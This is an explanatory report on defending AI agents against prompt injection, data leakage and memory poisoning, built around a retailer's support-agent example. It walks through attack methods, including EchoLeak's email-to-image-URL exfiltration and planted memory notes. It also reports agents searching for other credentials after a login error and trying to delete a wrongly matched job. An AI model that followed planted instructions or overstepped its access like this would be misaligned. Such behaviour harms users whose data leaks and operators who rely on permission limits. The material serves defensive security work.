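Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A retailer that reads only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of using an agent that clicks through a partner's website.

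Anthropic tested browser agents with an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards around the model, 8.0% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An early set of safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. These rates are shares of all attacks, not the chance of at least one success in an environment. If the attacker used all 100 attempts, a 1.4% rate would mean an average of 1.4 successes per environment.

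The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation as for MemStrata, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Gavish (2026) likewise warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve this problem once and move on.

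### Training models to rank their sources

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks have often done much worse when attackers could adapt to the defence. This is true of all three common methods: training the model, marking untrusted text and detecting attacks.

Developers can train a model on examples in which a document contains an instruction and the right response is to ignore it. This is meant to teach the model to follow the ranking of authority described earlier, in which text from web pages and tools comes last. Such training addresses a central weakness, since Chu traces every tool-layer attack in the survey of agent security to the agent giving text more authority than its source should have.

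Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 on the same test suggests that developers can make the model itself more resistant, though the scores don't show which change in training was responsible. But newer models aren't always more resistant. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5, and the other GPT-5.6 models were less resistant than Sol.

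Ranking also has to allow for documents that should influence what the agent does. The retailer's policy page contains instructions such as "refund damaged goods in full", which the agent must follow to do its job. The note "leave with neighbour" is a legitimate instruction too, but for the courier. The model therefore has to treat each instruction according to who wrote it and what that person may decide, rather than reject every command in retrieved text. The customer can decide where the courier leaves her parcel, but not how much the retailer refunds.

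The model can only apply such distinctions if it knows where the text came from, so they depend on the provenance records described earlier.

### Marking untrusted text

In marking, the surrounding program places labels or tags around each retrieved passage or tool payload to show its source, and the developer instructs the model to treat the enclosed text as evidence and never as a command. David C writes that Microsoft found such techniques make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help, though he gives no figures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which the company combines with strengthened instructions and a detector.

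Marking text by its source takes little work, and the retailer already has much of the information it needs. The program can use the record of who wrote each field to label the delivery note as the customer's words and a review as a stranger's. It should add the label itself and never accept one that comes with the text.

But the label enters the same sequence of tokens as the text it describes, and the model may still give that text too much weight. Marking therefore doesn't separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does. The effect of a label's wording can also be hard to predict. In the earlier experiments with outdated documents, a label calling a passage "most current" made some models more likely to repeat an expired rule. A developer should test each label with both legitimate documents and planted instructions, because a label that is too strict may lead the agent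 to ignore the refund policy.

### Detecting planted orders

A detector checks incoming text before the model reads it, and the program then removes the suspicious passage, stops the run or alerts an employee. The simplest detectors search for known phrases. David C advises against relying on such lists, since attackers can express the same order in endless ways. Phrase searches also flag harmless text. Most of the texts that matched the first phrase search in Google's scan were harmless, because security researchers use the same phrases when they write about attacks.

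More capable detectors use a language model to judge the purpose of a passage. Google needed both a model and human reviewers to get reliable results, but an agent can't wait for a person to check every passage. These detectors also have to process the attacker's text, so they can make some of the same mistakes as the agents they protect.

False alarms remain a problem even with an accurate detector, because genuine attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer's agent reads 100,000 passages a day and ten of them contain planted orders. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages would produce, on average,

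10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Employees could not sensibly investigate them all, so the program has to respond automatically, and the right response depends on the source. It can drop a flagged customer review with little harm when there are hundreds of others. But a flagged passage from the official policy could contain the rule the agent needs, so an alarm there should stop the refund and send the case to an employee.

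A detector can also look for repeated attempts rather than judge each text separately. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and failed calls may reveal them while they do. If the agent reads a delivery note and then tries to refund five orders, and the program rejects the request, the log should link the rejected call to that note and the account that wrote it.

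Blocking the account early reduces the number of attempts. At a success rate of 1% per independent attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100. The retailer can do this for delivery notes because each note belongs to an account and an order. On the open web, an attacker can get a new attempt whenever any company's agent reads a page containing the attack, and no single company sees all the failures.

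## Limiting what the agent can read, send and change

Models and detectors will miss some planted instructions, so the retailer also has to limit what an agent that follows one can do. These limits belong in ordinary software outside the model, because a planted instruction may change which order the model requests but can't change the rules that the order system applies. The same limits reduce the damage from mistakes that involve no attacker.

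### How access rules get lost

A document store normally records who may open each file. Indexing software often reads the store through an account that can open everything, and the index lacks the access rules unless a developer copies them too. Suppose the retailer's wiki holds the public refund policy and a staff page on the signs of refund fraud. Customers can't open the staff page, but a support agent that searches an index of the whole wiki could quote it to them.

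Telling the model to keep the page secret is weak protection. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 16 deal with extracting private content through a system's answers. Some methods test whether a particular document is in the index, while others recover unknown content piece by piece through repeated queries. If the retailer wants to use the fraud page, a separate program should apply it, so that the page's text never enters a customer conversation.

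Access rules can also be too loose where the data is originally stored. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and groups that no one has reviewed in years (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). According to Microsoft, this oversharing is one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

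Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for agents, told John that it had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gave no count. His explanation, which is plausible, is that companies relied partly on badly protected files being hard to find, and an agent makes them easy to find. A company should therefore look for overshared files before it connects an agent to them.

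### Filtering before or after the search

A system that knows the access rules can apply them after the search or during it. Filtering afterwards means searching the whole index and then removing the results that the user may not read. Suppose an employee may read 20% of the documents and the search returns ten results. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being readable, then

average number left = 10 × 0.2 = 2

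chance that none are left = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

About one search in nine would leave the model with nothing, even if the employee could read a relevant passage further down the ranking.

Independence is a generous assumption, because documents on the same topic often have the same access rules. Suppose half of the employee's questions concern topics on which she may read 35% of the documents, and the other half concern topics on which she may read 5%. An average of two results still remain, but the chance that none do rises to

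½ × 0.65¹⁰ + ½ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

Retrieving 50 results instead of ten helps. In the simpler case, an average of ten remain and an empty result becomes very unlikely, but fewer than ten would still remain about 44% of the time.

Filtering during the search avoids the problem, because the retriever considers only passages that the user is allowed to read and returns ten whenever ten exist. Each document's access rules must then be stored with every one of its passages, and the index must be able to filter by them efficiently. The copied rules can also become outdated, so someone who has lost access to a document may still find it until the next index update.

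The safest arrangement uses both methods. The search filters by the rules in the index, and the program then checks the few selected passages against the document store's current rules before the model receives them. If a semantic cache stores an answer written for a manager and reuses it for a junior employee, the search filter never runs, so the program should keep separate caches for groups with different access.

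### Acting on someone else's behalf

Tool calls can bypass a user's access limits in much the same way. The support agent serves every customer, so the retailer may connect it to the order system through a service account (one that belongs to a program) with access to every order. If the model requests order 4417 instead of 4471, the order system returns another customer's address, because the request is valid and comes from an authorised account.

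The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. For an agent, this comes to

permitted actions = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task requires)

where ∩ keeps only the actions found in all three sets. The customer may view all her orders. The agent may look up orders and issue refunds, but not change delivery addresses. The task concerns order 4471. The agent should therefore be able to look up and refund that order and no other.

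OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a way to enforce limits on what an agent can read, send and change. When a task begins, the program creates a token that records who requested the task, which agent is running it and what it allows. The program exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and action, and keeps them out of the model's context. The system that holds the data or money makes its own check. To stop a task, an operator has to end the run and revoke its credentials, since another service may still hold a valid one.

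The guide reports no measurements, but one of its examples shows why a spending limit isn't enough. An invoice agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

Real agents have overstepped in similar ways without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. After a login error, one agent searched the computer for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another agent, asked to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else.

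### Why three harmless powers can be dangerous together

An agent that stays within its user's permissions can still send that user's data to an attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

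Some of the ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. An agent without an email tool may still be able to leak private text by displaying an image from a website. The user's software loads the image by sending a request to an address that the model wrote, and that address can contain the text. Willison also describes an MCP server for GitHub that combined all three capabilities. An agent using it could read public issue reports that anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

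Permission checks on individual tools may miss such an attack because, as Chu notes, the harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. A developer therefore has to review which tools an agent can use in the same session, as well as each tool separately.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined all three capabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, the retriever could bring the email into the same context as internal documents. The instructions led Copilot to put confidential details in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details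 to the attacker.

Several safeguards stood in the way, but each depended on an assumption that turned out to be false.

| Layer | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Planted instructions look like orders to an AI system | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Retrieval | Text from outside the company can share a context with internal files | The outside text influenced what Copilot did with the files |
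| Link filter | Links in an answer use the usual notation | The filter didn't recognise another valid notation |
| Display software | Loading an image is harmless | The request for the image carried private text |
| List of approved websites | Requests to an approved Microsoft service can't reach an attacker | The service could fetch pages from other sites |

The attack could expose any email or file that the employee could open and Copilot could retrieve. Stricter checks on the employee's permissions would not have stopped it, because the attack only required Copilot to read what she was already allowed to read.

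Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Reddy and Gujral call it the first such attack on a deployed system, but that could be true only of attacks that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that placed private email content in a link the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison lists 14 similar data theft flaws in AI products between April 2023 and February 2025.

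Suppliers usually fixed these flaws by closing the outbound channel, according to Willison. That prevents the particular theft but doesn't make the model harder to deceive, and an attacker may find another channel. A year after EchoLeak became public, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that researchers had found another Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes.

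### Confidential emails and a failure without an attacker

Access rules can also fail because of an ordinary programming error. Companies that use Copilot can label emails as confidential and set a rule to stop it from processing them. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway when they were in a user's Drafts or Sent Items folder. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and quotes a Microsoft advisory confirming that Copilot had processed labelled emails incorrectly.

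In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft confirmed the error and said it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide. It added that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact.

The claim about access is plausible, since the emails were the user's own. But the companies had set separate rules for who could read an email and whether Copilot could process it, and the second rule failed. This matters even if the reader is authorised, because a user might paste the summary into an unlabelled document, or an instruction like the one in EchoLeak might make Copilot send the text elsewhere. Neither account reports that either of these happened.

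Since a release on 1 July 2026, Microsoft Copilot has given the files it generates the highest sensitivity label found in the data used, as Kusenberg (2026) describes in *Copilot Created the Document*. In his test with invented data, Copilot automatically labelled a report "Highly Confidential". Such a label doesn't prevent Copilot from processing the original documents. Preventing that still requires a separate rule, which a company can check by placing a labelled dummy email in every folder and asking the assistant to summarise it.

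### Separating planning from reading

A stronger design keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads documents and payloads and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools. The surrounding software records where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy before running it.

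For the cracked kettle, the planning model might write a program with these steps:

1. Look up order 4471.
2. Search for the rule on damaged goods. If a partner sold the item, also search for the partner terms.
3. Have the reading model extract the deadline for reporting damage.
4. If the claim is within the deadline, refund the item at the price in the order system.

The delivery note can't add a fifth step, because the planning model never reads it. It also can't change the amount if the policy accepts amounts only from the order system's price field.

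*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which systems a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can block the same message because it tracks where the data came from. The paper also notes that CaMeL's programs are difficult to analyse before they run because they use a restricted form of Python, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow.

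The main drawback is reduced flexibility. In the original kettle run, the agent found that a partner had sold the item and searched again. CaMeL's planning model has to plan for that possibility in advance. It also can't follow a repair manual that it isn't allowed to read. A developer could let it revise the plan after seeing the extracted values, but those values would have to take a form that can't contain instructions, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list.

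CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the evidence is true. If someone plants a page with a false deadline, the reading model may extract that deadline, and the program will use it while carrying out the correct steps.

### Restricting powers within one session

A simpler approach is to restrict which powers an agent can have at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows at most two of three properties in a session:

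- [A] The agent processes untrusted input.
- [B] It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property makes the rule broader than Willison's warning, since it covers unwanted refunds as well as data theft. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with human approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. The developer can also restrict sending to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft, which limits C.

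An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to send anything out before it opens internal files. The loss has to be permanent because an instruction planted in a web page may still be in the agent's context.

Meta presents the rule as a design principle and reports no test of how many attacks it prevents or how many tasks it makes impossible. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or misleading answers, and that a user may confirm a request without reading it.

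### When people approve by habit

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running many commands. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

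The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee protecting company money. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making its automated check the default. But even if employees caught dangerous requests several times as often as the testers did, many would still get through.

Frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control much of a computer. But users rejected 39% of the complete plans that Claude Code presented. Many of those rejections may have been about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

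An automated approver doesn't get tired, but it has to balance the risk of missing dangerous actions against that of interrupting safe ones. Anthropic's account of how it built its approver reports results for a fast filter alone and for the full system, in which a slower review re-examines whatever the filter flags.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
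|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If a task requires ten harmless actions and each has an independent chance of being blocked, the fast filter would interrupt 59% of such tasks and the full system about 4%. The agent can often find another way to finish an interrupted task. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

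The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return. An instruction planted in a tool's output therefore can't influence the approver directly, but it may still lead the agent to make a harmful call that looks reasonable.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how much approvers reduce successful prompt injection. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% to 5.83%. Against three Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's check and none succeeded with it, so the test shows little about what the check adds for those models. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer after the test.

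### The support agent before and after a redesign

Suppose the retailer built its first support agent by connecting every available tool through one account with broad permissions. The table compares that version with a safer one. The $50 and $2,000 limits are only examples.

| Power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading policies | The whole staff wiki | Public policy pages only |
| Reading reviews | In the same session as refunds | In a separate session without order data or the refund tool |
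| Looking up orders | Any order | Only orders of the customer who has logged in |
| Issuing refunds | Any order and any amount | One item from the order in the claim, at the price paid; above $50, only with an employee's approval |
| Total automatic refunds | No limit | $2,000 a day |
| Sending messages | Any email address; outside links and images allowed | The current chat and the customer's registered address; no outside links or images |
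| Credentials | One permanent key | Short-lived credentials for one task, which the model never sees |

The program takes the customer's identity from her login, so the model can't change it by writing a different name or number. The payment system enforces the refund limits itself, as OpenAI recommends. The agent's permission to write to memory needs its own limits.

Suppose the planted delivery note causes the model to request refunds for the customer's last five purchases, worth $300. In the first version, the agent can send all five refunds. In the second, the model may still request them, but the payment system rejects every request except the one for the kettle. If the model is also misled about the damage, the retailer loses $45.

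The daily limit on automatic refunds protects against an attack that reaches many customers. If a partner company plants an instruction in a product description and the instruction affects 400 conversations in a day, refunds of $45 each would cost $18,000. The limit stops automatic payments at $2,000 and sends further claims to employees. It may also delay refunds to honest customers on a busy day, so the retailer should set it somewhat above the usual daily total of small refunds.

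The redesigned agent still has all three properties in Meta's rule, since it reads customers' text, has access to order data and can send money. For small refunds, the fixed checks serve as the "reliable means of validation" that the rule allows in place of human approval. Larger refunds go to a person. If the retailer issues 10,000 refunds a month and 4% exceed $50, employees have to approve 400 a month, or about 20 per working day. If they had to approve every refund, they would get about 500 requests a day, and the evidence from Claude Code suggests that they would soon stop reading them carefully.

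Each request should show the item, amount, recipient and delivery date, taken directly from the order system, next to the customer's own words. The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting an invalid request, such as a refund for an item the customer never bought. The payment system should block that refund whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve many of these requests, the retailer should reduce their workload or add more automatic checks.

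## Controlling what the system writes to its own memory

The payment system can reject a refund triggered by a planted instruction, but it can't stop the agent from storing a false note about the session. The agent may then act on that note months later, when the original conversation is no longer in its context.

### How a guess becomes a stored fact

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 works. When new messages arrive, the software finds related notes by their embeddings and gives them to a language model along with the recent conversation. The model writes new notes, which may be single facts, corrections of older facts or a summary of the session. The software indexes these notes and adds them to later prompts, where they influence the next notes the model writes.

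*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four events that can trigger a write to memory. A message may ask the agent to remember something, or the developer's instructions may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The program may have the model summarise a session that is ending or has become too long. Some agents also save a finished task as a procedure to reuse. Typically, nothing checks the new entry before it is saved.

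Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle later reports a broken toaster. The model writes in its working notes, "second damage claim this year, could be the courier, could be misuse". The session summary shortens this to "repeated damage claims, possible refund misuse". At the next update, the model combines the summary with older notes and writes "history of refund misuse". The following spring, the agent reads that line and turns down an honest claim. It then stores a note about the refusal, which looks like further evidence of misuse.

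*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reproduced this loss of caution with mem0 and a similar product, LangMem. Kwon gave both products five wordings of a casual remark that a colleague had been promoted to administrator. Both turned every wording into a flat statement about her access rights, while a store that kept the original words did not. Kwon then gave the false claim to five models that had to approve or refuse access requests. When the claim was a flat statement, each model wrongly approved 81% of the requests, apparently all those that the claim would have justified. When it said "probably", two Claude models approved none and the other three models approved 24–40%. But "reportedly" was as persuasive as a flat statement for four of the five models.

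The agent also wrongly approved requests when no one had made a false remark. In some test sessions, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a conversation the software never received. The agent wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. It approved none when the session included the correction. These scenarios are small and invented, so they show how the error arises but not how often it occurs in use.

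### Mistakes that nobody planted

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 unedited notes that memory software had written about two collections of test conversations. They searched everything said before each note for evidence supporting its full meaning, and 17% to 21% of the notes were not fully supported. A note can fail this test even if every detail in it is true, for example by turning a plan into a completed event or adding a cause that nobody mentioned. The percentages are approximate because language models did most of the labelling.

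A wrong note can also prevent its own correction. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" and becomes less likely to call the service again, so it doesn't find out that the service has recovered. If the support agent stores "the partner's order lookup doesn't work" after one timeout, it may send every later partner claim to an employee.

### Generated text that returns as evidence

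Errors can spread in a similar way when a company indexes an agent's output alongside its original documents. Suppose the retailer adds closed support tickets to the policy index, including one in which the agent wrongly promised a full refund for an ex-display toaster. The next question about an ex-display toaster may match that ticket better than the official policy. If the agent then repeats the promise and the retailer indexes the new ticket too, correcting the first ticket will no longer remove the error from the index.

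A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let e be the chance that an answer contains a new mistake, and f the share of answers that rely on an earlier generated answer and repeat any mistake in it. If nobody corrects anything, the long-run share of wrong answers, w, satisfies

w = fw + (1 − fw)e

w = e / (1 − f + fe)

If the model makes a new mistake in 2% of answers and 50% of answers rely on earlier ones, about 3.9% of answers are wrong. If 90% rely on earlier ones, about 17% are wrong, even though the rate of new mistakes is still 2%.

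Generated text accumulates quickly. In one test in *Forget the Lineage*, the model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 conversational turns, about one for every three. Several notes from the same conversation can appear to confirm one another, just as copied web pages can. In their audit, Liu and Zhao therefore never count an earlier note as independent evidence for a new claim from the same history.

The retailer should do the same by keeping the agent's answers out of the index it uses for refund questions. This may exclude a past answer that explains a rule more clearly than the policy does, but an employee can check a useful answer and add it to the official page.

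### Memories that outsiders plant

AgentPoison (2024) was an early demonstration that planted records could change an agent's later actions. Dash and colleagues note that it required direct access to the memory, which an outsider rarely has. MINJA, an attack from 2025, needed only ordinary queries to the agent. Chu reports that it got its records stored 98.2% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) says that MINJA's developers claim a success rate of over 70% on most datasets, but cautions that they tested it in largely idealised settings.

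Newer experiments assume that the attacker controls only a document or web page that a user gives to the assistant. Such an attack has to succeed at three steps:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step for six models. They placed false information about the user in 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 of them, the information concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar traits, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how the agent acts. They then checked whether the agent followed the saved note in a new session without the document. The table covers assistants that choose what to remember.

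| Model | Stored false preferences or beliefs | Stored false notes about actions | Acted on the note in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The system retrieved the false note in 94–98% of related tasks but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. Across all three steps, the researchers estimate that 3% to 66% of attacks on related tasks succeed, depending on the model. The top of that range is lower than the separate rates would suggest. Claude's low total comes almost entirely from the first step, since it acted on most of the false notes that got past that step.

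An agent's vulnerability to planted text depends on the design of its memory as well as on its model. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, that used the same model. Planted text entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, it affected a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. This probably also means that OpenClaw makes less use of legitimate notes.

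Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal whether an agent is vulnerable to notes planted in its memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents whose accuracy was 91–97% without planted notes, but planted notes shifted 55–67% of answers towards the attacker's goal. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users.

Detectors for planted instructions are only a partial defense. The best one that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the attacks with conspicuous patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

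### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Some businesses are already trying to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor.

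In Microsoft's invented example of the intended effect, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog, forgets about it, and weeks later receives a strong recommendation for the cloud services of the company the button promotes.

Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but its evidence consists of attempts by 31 companies, and it gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. Even so, a simple provenance record that lists the source as "user" would be misleading, because the request arrives as if the user had typed it.

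### Storing only what someone has confirmed

The support agent doesn't need a language model to record a refund. Ordinary software can copy the item, amount and date from the payment system, so the record won't include a guess about misuse. But payment systems don't record why a customer was upset or how she likes to be contacted. Before saving a note about a preference, the agent can ask her to confirm the exact wording.

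Having another model check every note is less reliable. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 notes, of which 313 had support in the conversation and 78 did not. In the strictest test with Qwen3-30B, the checker removed 18 of the unsupported notes but also 29 of the supported ones, so the unsupported share fell only from 20% to 17%. Across all models and methods, checkers accepted 59–89% of the unsupported notes.

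A more modest goal is to record guesses as guesses. Kwon instructed the memory software to preserve any doubt in the original remark. This reduced wrong approvals from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted normally on confident statements. However, the agent also left more work to people, who had to make 70% of the decisions based on doubtful remarks, up from 35%.

### Recording where a note came from

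A provenance record for memory should include the session, the source of the claim, the date and how certain the source was. Putting these in separate labelled fields is safer than adding them to the sentence that states the claim. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in both forms and had models compress them severely. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the notes with a labelled field and 14% of those with a remark in brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 56% and 41%. Even labelled doubts were often lost, so the program should store these fields outside the text that the model rewrites.

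This test measured what remained in the store, not whether an agent took it into account. In the access experiment, an "unverified" tag had no effect on two of the five models, and a statement falsely attributed to an official system worked as well as a plain one. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but they then also passed on every decision where the memory was correct.

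The surrounding program should therefore enforce limits based on the record, for example by keeping unconfirmed notes out of refund decisions. This loses some useful context, since a customer's unconfirmed account may be true.

### Separating notes, letting them expire and reviewing them

The retailer should give each customer a separate memory, which the program selects using her login. Text from one customer's session then can't reach another customer through the agent's notes. Separate memories also prevent the agent from detecting that ten customers have received cracked kettles from the same batch, but employees can find such patterns in the order data.

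Within one customer's memory, the program can store facts from the order system separately from anything from a message, document or web page. Dash and colleagues recommend this kind of source isolation but don't test it. A weaker version is to tag outside text and instruct the model not to form memories from it. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, a combination of tags and instructions cut the storage of false notes about actions from 91.5% to 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but only from 88.5% to 28% for DeepSeek. An instruction refined by automatic search reduced the rate for Kimi to 2.5%, but an adapted attack raised it to 37.5%.

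Expiry limits how long an error can last. A note about a delivery problem might expire after 90 days, while a contact preference could stay until the customer changes it. If the period is too short, customers have to repeat themselves. Choosing the period also depends on time cues that may disappear when the model writes the note. For example, "I'm staying with my sister" might become "lives with her sister", which looks permanent. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) was designed to test this problem. When a customer gives a new address, the system also has to retire the old one, as with outdated policy facts.

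People can catch some of the remaining errors. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. The retailer could show each customer the agent's notes about her in her account. Employees can't read every note carefully, so they should concentrate on those that could lead the agent to refuse a claim.

A note should never be the only evidence for a decision about money. When Kwon gave three models access to a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong approvals and still decided every case themselves. The support agent can likewise use a note to decide what to look up, then base the refund decision on the order system and the current policy.

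### Why deleting one note may leave the error behind

If an employee deletes the line "possible refund misuse", the later summary still says "history of refund misuse", and the note about the refused claim is still there. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests this by deleting a source record and checking whether an agent can recover its content from a summary written before the deletion. For attacks, *MemoryDojo* (2026) similarly records whether planted text reaches a later task because the original note survived or because the system copied it into new notes.

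If every note lists the notes and messages it was based on, the program can follow these links and remove everything that depends on the error. Deleting a whole summary would also remove correct information, such as the customer's preference for email. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes regenerating the summary from the remaining sources instead. This requires another model call for each affected summary, and the new version can contain new mistakes.

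The links between notes and their sources are often incomplete. When a note's listed sources didn't support it, Liu and Zhao found support elsewhere in the conversation in about 60% of cases, so the memory software had failed to list relevant messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a summary that discards its sources also removes the record that a later deletion would need.

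A more thorough remedy is rollback, which restores the memory to a version saved before the error. The retailer then loses every good note written since, unless it has kept the original sessions and can reprocess them without the faulty one. Rollback also doesn't undo the agent's past actions, so an employee has to use the traces to find the customer whose claim the agent refused.

Keeping old versions makes rollback possible but conflicts with requests to erase personal data. Some systems hide a retired note from normal searches and keep it for audits, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes. Other copies can remain by accident. *Forget the Lineage* reports that deleted text can survive in unused parts of a database, index files and backups, and that mem0 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted note into its history table. The agent doesn't normally search these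 places, but restoring a backup can bring the note back. The retailer should therefore keep a list of deleted notes' identifiers, without their text, and delete those notes again after every restore.

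## Testing the assembled system and tracing its failures

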